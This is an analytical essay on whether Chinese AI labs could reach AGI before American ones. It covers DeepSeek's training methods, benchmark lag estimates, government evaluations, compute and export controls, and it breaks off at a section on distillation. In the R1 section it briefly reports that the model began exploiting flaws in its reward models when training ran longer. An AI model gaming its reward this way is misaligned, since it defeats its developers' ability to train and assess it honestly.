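# Whether a Chinese lab could reach AGI before American labs

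## What the question asks, and the Chinese models that raised it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. No company has met that standard yet, and the three that have come closest, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are American. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps records of AI models, rates them on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks into a single scale. Every model at the top of that scale since 2023 has come from the United States, with Chinese companies some months behind. Whether a Chinese company could overtake the American ones became a serious question in the winter of 2024–25, when DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company funded by its founder's hedge fund, released two models close to the best American ones and said the main training run had cost under $6 million.

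Definitions of AGI differ, and the choice of definition could affect which lab reaches it first. Matching "skilled people" is a lower bar than matching the best expert in every field, and "cognitive work" leaves out manual labour. A lab that is strong in mathematics and programming might meet a narrow definition well before a broad one. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) mentions AGI without defining it.

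### "First", and two ways of being behind

A lab could be the first to have AGI running internally, the first to release it, or the first to convince outsiders that it has built it. These milestones can be months apart. OpenAI announced its model o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025. If a Chinese lab had released an equally capable model that February, it would have been first to release even though OpenAI had built its model earlier. Recognition could come later still, because there is no agreed test for AGI and rivals have strong reasons to dispute a claim. Having the system internally probably matters most, since a lab can use it for its own research before selling it. But nearly all the public evidence is about releases, because those are mostly what outsiders see.

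"Months behind" is ambiguous too. It can mean how long ago the leader had the capability that the follower has now (the backward-looking lag), or how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present capability (the forward-looking lag). For example, DeepSeek released V3.2 on 1 December 2025. Epoch AI scores that model at 144.6, practically level with OpenAI's o4-mini (144.9), which came out on 16 April 2025, so DeepSeek's backward-looking lag was seven and a half months.

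The best American model on that December day was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, at 154.0. DeepSeek's forward-looking lag was the time it would need to gain the missing 9.4 points, which nobody could measure then. At its pace since January 2025 (5.3 points in a little over ten months), DeepSeek would have needed about a year and a half. That estimate is crude, since it extends a straight line through scores with error bars of several points. But a follower that matches the leader's score from seven months earlier can need much more than seven months to catch up if the leader has sped up in the meantime.

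### DeepSeek V3: how it works and what it cost

A language model is a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. An ordinary "dense" model uses every parameter to process every token. V3, which DeepSeek released in late December 2024, is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, so it has the storage of a very large network but does about as much computation per token as a much smaller one. The router learns its own way of dividing tokens among the experts, which need not follow subjects, although popular accounts describe one expert for maths and another for coding.

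The idea was not new. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) traces it back through Mixtral (January 2024) to Google's GShard (2020), and concludes that V3's architecture did not appear suddenly. DeepSeek added a good deal of careful engineering, much of it to work around the limits of its chips. It trained V3 on the H800, which Nvidia developed for the Chinese market to comply with earlier US export rules (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, 2026). H800s exchange data with one another more slowly than the chips American labs use. DeepSeek scheduled the work so that a chip could calculate on one batch while the data for another was in transit.

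It also did most of the multiplications with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which halves the memory they take and speeds up the arithmetic. It kept higher precision for the steps where rounding errors would build up. Routers tend to overload a few experts while the chips that hold the others sit idle. The usual fix is to penalize uneven loads during training, which makes the model slightly worse at its main task. DeepSeek instead raised or lowered each expert's chance of selection according to its load. It also trained V3 to predict the next two tokens instead of only the next one, so that the model learned more from each stretch of text.

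Another measure, multi-head latent attention, saves memory when the model is in use. A model keeps a record of every earlier token, and V3 compresses that record. According to *How DeepSeek Did It*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, V3's record takes 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. For a text of 100,000 tokens, that is 7 gigabytes instead of 52.

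The famous cost figure is one multiplication. DeepSeek reported 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip) and assumed a rental price of $2 an hour:

2,788,000 × $2 = $5.576 million

A second sum gives the training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in the run. Each active parameter costs about two operations per token on the way forward through the network and about four more on the way back, when the training algorithm works out the corrections. V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so:

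6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Epoch AI estimates that training took 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations. Spread over the reported hours, that is roughly 330 trillion operations per second per chip, about a third of an H800's rated 16-bit speed. That rate is ordinary for a large run, so the reported hours are believable.

The $5.58 million figure is the cost of training V3 once, after the lab had worked out how to do it. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* says that the total leaves out earlier research and trial experiments on architecture, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries and data collection.

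### R1: learning to reason from checkable answers

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, meaning one that writes out a long chain of working before it answers. OpenAI had introduced the type a few months earlier with o1 and had published little about the training. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, described theirs in detail. They started from the V3 base model and first made an experimental version, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, that is, by trial, error and reward. One round goes like this:

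1. The training program draws a question whose answer it can check: a maths problem with a known result, or a programming task with test cases.
2. The model writes 16 separate attempts.
3. Fixed rules score each attempt for a correct answer and for the right layout. Nobody grades the reasoning itself.
4. The program compares each score with the group. An attempt's "advantage" is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation.
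5. An update makes the attempts with positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, with a cap on how far one update can move the model.

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, scoring 1 for right and 0 for wrong gives a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are right, or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing, so the questions have to be hard enough that some attempts fail but easy enough that some succeed.

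R1-Zero trained for 10,400 such steps, with 32 questions in each. Its score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent as the model went back over its own working. Guo and colleagues present this as reasoning that emerged without human examples. That is mostly fair, but the base model had already read a lot of worked mathematics on the web, including pages with answers from OpenAI's models, so reinforcement learning had existing patterns of reasoning to select from. A second reservation is that "wait" became common only after step 8,000, close to when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length.

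R1-Zero was also hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek first trained the base model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then repeated the reinforcement learning with a small reward for using one language. It collected about 600,000 correct worked solutions from the resulting model, added 200,000 examples of writing and other general tasks, and trained on the combined set. A last round of reinforcement learning added models that scored responses for helpfulness and harmlessness. DeepSeek used these scores only in the final 400 steps because the model began to exploit flaws in them when training went on longer. The method's main limit is that it relies on rules to check answers, and much of the work in any definition of AGI can't be checked that way.

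R1 scored about the same as o1 in mathematics (79.8% to 79.2% on AIME) and competitive programming. It scored lower on graduate-level science questions (71.5% to 75.7%) and much lower on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts (30.1% to 47.0%). DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because o1 was hard to access from mainland China. R1 had caught up with the model OpenAI was selling, but OpenAI had already announced a stronger one, o3.

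### Why markets reacted

In the last week of January 2025, investors sold shares in Nvidia and other companies that depend on AI spending. The $5.6 million figure for V3 was by then a month old. Maginative's *deepseek v3 achieves frontier ai performance at a fraction of the cost* reports that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called it "a joke of a budget" on the day V3 was released. R1 made the figure hard to ignore because it was built on V3, matched o1 in mathematics, and had weights that anyone could download.

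*Dispelling DeepSeek Myths, Studying V3*, from the analyst firm Creative Strategies, sets out the comparison that alarmed people. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had put the cost at $100 million for current models and closer to $1 billion for those in training. If a competing model could be trained for a twentieth of $100 million, much of the planned spending on chips looked unnecessary. But neither had explained what his numbers covered, and the figures may have included the failed runs and experiments that DeepSeek left out. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* attributes the misunderstanding to the public reaction, since DeepSeek had openly stated the exclusion.

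Compute gives a fairer comparison than dollars, and it shows a real but much less startling saving. Epoch AI estimates that training V3 took about a sixth as many operations as training GPT-4, a model 21 months older.

### The models that followed

DeepSeek was one of several Chinese companies releasing open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Alibaba released more than 100 models from its Qwen 2.5 family in 2024, according to Jin and colleagues. Two start-ups, Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, and Z.ai, which makes GLM, also moved towards open release. Over the following year the lead among open models passed back and forth between Chinese companies.

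Moonshot's Kimi K3 (July 2026) caused the biggest stir since R1. Axios wrote in *China just erased America's AI lead* that "America's commanding lead in advanced AI is gone," though it added that OpenAI and Anthropic had newer systems on the way. K3 extends V3's design. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, another DeepLearning.AI article, estimates that about 50 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters work on each token. That would make K3 four times the size of V3 with only about a third more computation per token. Most of its attention layers keep a fixed-size memory instead of comparing each new token with all earlier ones. Moonshot says that such changes, with better data, made training about 2.5 times as efficient as for its previous models. *China Focus* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, reported this as a 250 percent increase, which would mean 3.5 times as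 efficient.

Releases came quickly after that. Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8 within days and launched it in August, as TechNode reported in *Alibaba launches next-gen Qwen3.8 with 2.4 trillion parameters* (2026). DeepSeek officially released the smaller of its V4 models on 31 July and said the larger would follow soon, according to *Chinese firms including DeepSeek, MiniMax unveil new AI achievements* (Liu, 2026). In October Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro, which is K3 with further training. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) lists it at 3 trillion parameters, but Kimi's own site already called K3 "3T-class", so the figure is probably K3's size rounded up.

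Alibaba's newest flagship, Qwen4-Max, is closed, meaning customers can use it but cannot download it. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, presents this as a break with earlier Qwen flagships, but Epoch's records list Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, as closed too. Alibaba still opens smaller models, most recently Qwen4-35B-A3B (TechNode, *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context*, 2026).

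| Developer | Model | Date | Parameters | Weights | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen3-235B | April 2025 | 235 billion | open | Epoch AI |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | 1 trillion | closed | Epoch AI |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 1 trillion | open | Epoch AI |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | fewer than Kimi K3 | open | *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* |
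| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | open | Xinhua |
| DeepSeek | V4 | V4-Flash official July 2026, V4-Pro then in preview | up to 1.6 trillion | open | Liu; *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.8 | August 2026 | 2.4 trillion | open release promised | TechNode; Xinhua |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 2026 | 3 trillion | open release promised for 4 November | Franzen |
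| Alibaba | Qwen4-Max | November 2026 | 2.4 trillion | closed | Stan |
| Alibaba | Qwen4-35B-A3B | December 2026 | 35 billion | open | TechNode |

DeepSeek has been slower with its next big model. It released V4.1 Flash, which has a new architecture, on 17 September 2026. In late October the name V5 appeared in its public code, but only as a placeholder, according to *下一波果然是大的，DeepSeek V5大模型已现身官方代码库* by the Chinese technology site 快科技 (2026). The site guessed that V5 would launch in November. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, reports a later date and says DeepSeek plans to train V5 mainly on Chinese chips, which is a harder task.

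## How many months behind: what the tests show

To estimate how many months a Chinese model is behind, a tester combines each model's benchmark scores into one number, then finds when an American model first reached the Chinese model's number. Both steps involve choices, and depending on those choices, estimates for the same model in July 2026 ranged from five weeks to six months.

### From test scores to months

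A plain average of scores works badly. Benchmarks differ in difficulty, testers rarely run every model on every benchmark, and a benchmark tells them little once all good models score near 100%. Testers have therefore borrowed item response theory, a method from psychology for scoring exams. In its simplest form each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and only the difference between them matters:

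P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

When ability equals difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. One more unit of ability raises that to 73%, and two units raise it to 88%. A program searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. A model that solves tasks most others fail gets a high ability estimate, even if it never took the tests the others did well on.

Epoch AI's index (ECI) applies this to whole benchmarks, giving each a slope as well as a difficulty. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, an analysis by the blogger scaling01 (2026), explains that a benchmark's difficulty is the ability at which a model scores 50%, and its slope is how fast scores climb around that point. New results shift the whole fit a little. DeepSeek V3.2 has moved from 144.6 to 146.6 since Epoch first scored it, though o4-mini, the American model it matched, moved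 almost as far.

DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released on 24 April 2026, is the clearest example of the second step. Epoch AI scores it at 149.7. OpenAI's GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, scores 150.0, so V4 Pro was eight and a half months behind. Scores seldom match this closely, so the tester usually has to count from the last American model below the Chinese score (which gives a longer lag), from the first one above it (a shorter lag), or from trend lines drawn through both countries' models. As a rule of thumb, one point is worth about 26 days, since the top score has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI.

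The margins of error are wide. The range for V4 Pro is 146.9 to 156.9, and ten points is more than eight months of progress at the frontier. Some of that uncertainty probably affects all models alike and cancels out in a comparison, but a lag estimated from one pair of models could still be off by a few months.

### Seven months for Chinese models, four for open ones

Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The longest gap probably dates from GPT-4, which led Epoch's index for about a year.

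Epoch AI also reports that between January and May 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. This doesn't show that China has cut its lag from seven months to four, because some Chinese models are closed and some open models are American. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, for example, is closed and scored 153.2, above the open Kimi K2.6 (151.4). The open models also include OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Google's Gemma 4. The two averages also cover different periods.

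Still, the strongest open models of early 2026 were Chinese, so Chinese models as a whole can't have been further behind than open ones over those months. The four-month figure is therefore some evidence that the lag had shrunk, though it looks a little short. Epoch puts the average gap at 8 points, which is nearly seven months at the usual pace. It compares 8 points to the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which took OpenAI eight and a half months. Kimi K2.6 came out five months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the first American model to score higher than K2.6.

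### The US government's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

The most careful test comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department. CAISI (2026) ran V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields and gave each field equal weight. It committed to the benchmarks in advance and gave every model the same agent software and token budget. To check its set-up, it reproduced the score DeepSeek reported on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science.

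Two of the nine were held-out tests, whose questions are not public. One was PortBench, a test built by CAISI in which a model rewrites a program in another language. The other was the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles.

| Benchmark | Field | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 | mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |
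| GPQA-Diamond | science | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (held out) | software | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (held out) | abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | hacking | 71% | 46% | 32% |

V4 Pro kept up with the American models on competition maths and fell well short on the two held-out tests and on hacking. Overall it came out at 800 points against 1,260 for GPT-5.5. CAISI reports ability on the Elo scale familiar from chess, where 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. So 460 points multiply them by

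10^(460/400) ≈ 14

On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, its odds of success are 1 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are 14 to 1, or about 93%. On a task that V4 Pro solves 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 61% of the time. Where V4 Pro already succeeds 97% of the time, the same 460 points add less than three percentage points, so the two models score almost the same in the maths competitions. On PortBench, their odds differ only by a factor of four or five, because a benchmark mixes tasks that both models solve easily with tasks that neither can do.

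CAISI concluded that V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5 and was about eight months behind. It also calculated that DeepSeek's published results would imply a lag of about two months. The six-month difference comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek picked the benchmarks in its report, and developers can tune a model to well-known benchmarks or accidentally train it on leaked questions. CAISI's comparison doesn't show how much each of these contributed.

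CAISI's results also warrant caution. NIST's September 2025 announcement of CAISI's first tests of DeepSeek models, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, quoted the commerce secretary as saying that "American AI dominates". Outsiders can't check PortBench, which CAISI had not yet described in detail. V4 Pro's hacking score is an estimate from a subset of the tasks, though hacking makes up a fifth of the total. CAISI concedes that its SWE-Bench scores tend to be lower than other testers', probably in part because of its token limits. Those limits applied to every model, but they could lower the score of a model that needs more tokens to reach an answer.

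I would worry more about all this if the result stood alone.

Epoch AI, a private institute that uses a different mix of benchmarks, also puts V4 Pro level with GPT-5. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking showed the same pattern of strengths when CAISI tested it in late 2025. It beat GPT-5 on one maths competition (93.1% to 91.8%) but scored far lower on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises (40.0% to 73.5%).

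### Kimi K3: one model, several lags

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 with results on 35 benchmarks. It beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. The list had no hacking tests and very little mathematics. scaling01 then worked out K3's lag in several ways:

| Method | Lag in months |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, nearest American models | 1.2 to 1.6 |
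| Artificial Analysis index, trend lines | 2.9 |
| Preliminary ECI, nearest American models | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Preliminary ECI, trend lines | 6.1 |
| Forward-looking, from Moonshot's or Z.ai's own trend | 8.6 to 8.8 |
| Forward-looking, from the trend for all Chinese models | 11 |

The index from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, is a weighted average with weights the firm chooses. Agent tasks and short programming problems made up 58% of it, and K3 is good at both. The ECI estimate also draws on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, where K3 scored below the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro. The blogger first predicted K3's ECI from its Artificial Analysis score and got 158.3. The estimate from the benchmarks themselves was 155.5, with a 90% interval of 153.9 to 158.2. The ECI is the better guide for a question about AGI because it is broader. K3's ECI score lies exactly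 on the Chinese trend line, according to thezvi in *On Kimi K3*.

The forward-looking figures are estimates of how long a Chinese model will take to match Claude Mythos Preview, which scaling01 puts at 161. The count starts on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic launched Mythos Preview to a limited group, so 11 months means March 2027. These estimates are longer than the backward-looking lags because the American trend is steeper.

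Jack Clark suspects that Moonshot tuned K3 to the usual benchmarks (*Import AI 465*), though as a co-founder of Anthropic he is hardly a neutral judge. K3's result on AA-Briefcase, a private set of office tasks that produce files such as spreadsheets and presentations, is evidence against this. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that the model came second with 1,543 points, behind Fable 5 (1,574) and ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol (1,501). Leaked questions can't explain that score, though heavy training on similar work might. K3 was slow, taking nearly an hour per task, and cost more to run than Opus 4.8.

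### Hacking

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measures how far open models trail closed ones in hacking. Clark quotes its finding that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro match closed models released four to seven months before them. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. That finding rests on 70 narrow tests. The gap was larger in The Last Ones, an exercise in which a model has to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. V4 Pro did worse there than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier for hacking.

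In the same exercise, K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts. On average it reached step 17, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a second test, the models had to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did in 20 of the 41 cases. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives overall scores of 32.2% for K3 and 76.2% for the best American models.

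The testers switched off the American models' safeguards, so the comparison includes abilities that ordinary customers can't use. Hacking skill may also become a poorer guide to general ability, because Moonshot deliberately weakened the exploit-writing skills of K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, before release (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

### Why a gap of 3% can be many months

Press reports often give the gap as a small percentage. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports that Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the best American model 2.7% ahead in March and called the gap "effectively closed". It also gives Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate of about 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. Bloomberg's figure had been 6% in June, after averaging 10% to 15% over the previous year (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026)).

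Stanford's 2.7% figure comes from a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers. Such leaderboards use Elo-type ratings, which have an arbitrary zero point. If the leader has 1,500 points, a 2.7% gap is about 40 points, and the leader wins about 56% of the votes. Adding 10,000 points to every rating would shrink the gap to 0.35% without any change in the models. Voters also ask many everyday questions that both models answer well, so their votes are a poor measure of performance on the hardest work.

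Small percentage gaps on ECI can also hide long delays. GPT-4, from March 2023, scores about 126, only 22% below Fable 5's 161, even though more than three years of progress separate them. V4 Pro scores less than 6% below GPT-5.5 but was eight months behind. A percentage gap is informative only if we also know how long the leader took to improve by that much.

### The lag in late 2026

When Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro in October, the model passed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis' index, Franzen reported. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives it 55 points and fourth place. K3 had scored 57 in July, so the firm has evidently made the index harder, and scores from different versions can't be compared. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) gives K3.1 Pro 46 to 47 points in December, 11 to 12 behind the leaders, which conflicts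 with the score of 55 unless the firm has revised the index again.

The gap looks larger on ECI. In its newsletter of 11 November 2026, Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174, and six days later it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied that score. Qwen3.7-Max's 153.2, from May, is among the high official Chinese scores, and the unofficial estimate for K3 is 155.5. American models passed 155.5 on 5 February 2026, with GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6. If no Chinese model has improved on K3, the backward-looking lag in early December is ten months. K3.1 Pro or Alibaba's Qwen4-Max may well have improved on it, but even a score of 161 would leave China more than seven months behind, because GPT-5.5 Pro reached that level in April.

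The lag is longer when measured by the time Moonshot would need to catch up. K3 scored 18.5 points below Fable 5.2. At Moonshot's pace of 13.8 points a year, which scaling01 estimated in July, the company would reach Fable 5.2's score in November 2027, a year after Anthropic released that model. This is a rough extrapolation from an unofficial score, but it suggests that the American jump in the autumn more than offset what Chinese labs had gained by the summer.

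### Models that outsiders can't test

All these lags compare released models. Between the labs' internal models, the lag is

public lag + (time American labs hold a model back − time Chinese labs do)

If Chinese models trail by eight months at public release, and American labs hold their models back for three months and Chinese labs for one, the true lag would be ten months. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, six weeks before its limited launch, but the public got the comparable Fable 5 only on 9 June. That is a delay of three and a half months, if the February version was as good as the later one. Chinese labs also hold models back, but probably for less time. scaling01 guesses that more thorough safety testing alone could add a month to the American delay.

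The difference may have grown since. Axios reported on 24 November 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that both companies have internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Without scores for those models, outsiders can't convert "far more powerful" into months. If the companies stopped releasing their best models, Chinese models could catch up with or even pass the best public American model while the gap between the two countries' best models stayed the same or widened.

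## Computing power, export controls and copying from American models

Chinese labs have stayed within months of American labs while using far less computing power. If better engineering explains this, a Chinese lab could eventually pull ahead. If Chinese labs have mainly learned from American models and rented American chips, they can follow closely but will find it hard to overtake American labs, and the US government can make even following harder. The evidence suggests that both explanations are partly right, but that learning from American models and renting American chips have mattered more than better engineering.

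### Amodei's argument

Dario Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, made the best-known argument that chips will decide the outcome. He runs Anthropic and wrote the essay in January 2025, the week after R1 came out. It goes like this:

1. Models improve smoothly as companies spend more on training them. In his illustration, a $1 million model solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%.
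2. The cost of any given capability falls, by his guess about fourfold a year, as methods and chips improve. Companies put the savings into stronger models, so they keep spending more.
3. V3 was roughly on that trend. After a year of normal progress, a model as good as the leading American ones should cost about a quarter as much. Amodei reckons that V3 was also worse than those models by a factor of two in cost terms, so a cost eight times lower would have been unremarkable.
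4. AI that is "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" will take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. It will most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027.
5. Several American companies will have that many chips. If China gets them too, two countries will have the technology. If it can't, only the US and its allies will, and they might make their lead last by using AI to build better AI.
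6. Only well-enforced export controls can keep China from getting the chips.

The third step passes a rough check. Amodei says Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models he had in mind, cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and eight times V3's $5.6 million is about $45 million.

He also thought DeepSeek had more chips than people supposed. It reportedly had 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips (the H100 and its relatives), worth about $1 billion. He guessed that the big American labs had only two or three times as many. If so, R1 is weak evidence of what a lab can do with a tenth of its rivals' chips.

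Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and gains if DeepSeek can't buy chips, which is a reason to check the forecasts. Enough time has now passed to do so.

The prediction about American chips was right. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI ended 2025 with the computing power of about 1.7 million H100s, and that Google DeepMind had between 1 million and 2.5 million. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. AI smarter than almost all humans hasn't arrived, but his prediction allows another year for it.

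ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the country's supply at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, about an eighth of the world's, with a range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. Epoch AI gives a lower figure, just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. It counts only chips that Chinese companies own, while ChinaTalk also includes those they rent or smuggle. Many companies share China's supply, and they need much of it to serve customers.

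Amodei's prediction about reasoning models was less accurate. He expected rising reinforcement learning costs to quickly end the period in which several companies could make good ones, but nearly two years later Chinese companies still do. So far, neither of his two futures has happened. The US leads, and China follows some months behind.

### The gap between labs

The computing power one lab can use matters more than its country's total. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu) combined. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, and its compute spending is growing fourfold a year.

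Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, can afford much more than MiniMax and Z.ai. But Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI. This weakens Amodei's sixth step, since most Chinese labs couldn't pay for millions of chips even if Nvidia were free to sell them.

Estimates for single models show a gap of similar size, along with some surprises. Epoch AI gives these figures, the ones for GPT-5, Grok 4 and Qwen3-Max being speculative:

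| Model | Country | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | China | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 139.3 |
| Grok 3 | US | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 138.7 |
| Grok 4 | US | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | US | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
| Qwen3-Max | China | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 145.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | China | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 145.1 |

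Training Kimi K2 Thinking took about a sixteenth of the compute used to train GPT-5. Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, took nearly 90 times as much as R1 and scored no higher, so a lab can waste compute. These figures cover only final training runs. Epoch AI finds that such runs are a small part of research compute at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, because most of it goes to experiments.

### How far behind should a tenfold gap leave a lab?

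Take two labs with equally good methods, one with a tenth of the other's compute. Suppose that a model's ability depends only on effective compute, meaning the number of operations multiplied by how much the lab's methods get out of each one. If effective compute grows at the same steady rate in both labs, the follower's lag in years is

lag = log(compute ratio) / log(growth per year)

If a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute and both grow their compute fourfold a year, the follower lags by log 10 / log 4 = 1.66 years, or 20 months. If methods also improve fourfold a year, effective compute grows 16-fold a year and the lag falls to log 10 / log 16 = 0.83 years, or 10 months. Faster growth shortens the lag because the follower reaches any given level sooner, even though the tenfold gap remains.

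The average measured lag since 2023 is seven months. Applying the formula in reverse, a seven-month lag corresponds to a compute ratio of 2.2 with fourfold growth and 5 with 16-fold growth. Something has therefore been offsetting a further factor of between 2 and 4.5 in the compute gap. With 16-fold growth, the compute gap alone would account for the ten-month lag of December 2026. The calculation is crude, and growth has not been steady, but it gives a rough size for the effect to be explained.

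### Engineering and published methods

Engineering is the explanation most flattering to Chinese labs, and it is partly right. DeepSeek invented the compressed memory used in V3 and the group-scoring method behind R1. A lab with small training runs also loses less when an unusual design fails, so it can take more risks. Jin and colleagues found that after the 2022 export controls, Chinese research shifted towards techniques that save compute, such as compression and cheaper fine-tuning.

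A better method helps a Chinese lab catch up only until American labs adopt it, and DeepSeek published its methods. American labs also have more compute for testing ideas and pay researchers more. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The biggest advances of recent years, including scaling laws and reasoning models, came from labs with plenty of chips.

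Followers also save effort by copying, since they know what works. A small academic team with only a rough description of DeepMind's protein-folding program AlphaFold 2 came fairly close to matching it within seven months, scoring about 80% on one measure to AlphaFold 2's 90%. Several labs matched o1 within months of its release. Even so, a lab that learned a rival's training method on release day would need perhaps three months to train its own model, and the rival would keep improving in the meantime. MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which would make little sense if copying could replace those experiments.

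Epoch AI doubts that either route makes up for a tenfold gap, partly because American labs read Chinese papers too.

### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains one model (the student) on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher). The student gains much of the teacher's ability at far lower cost. Strictly, the term means training on the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token, but most people now also use it for training on the teacher's finished text.

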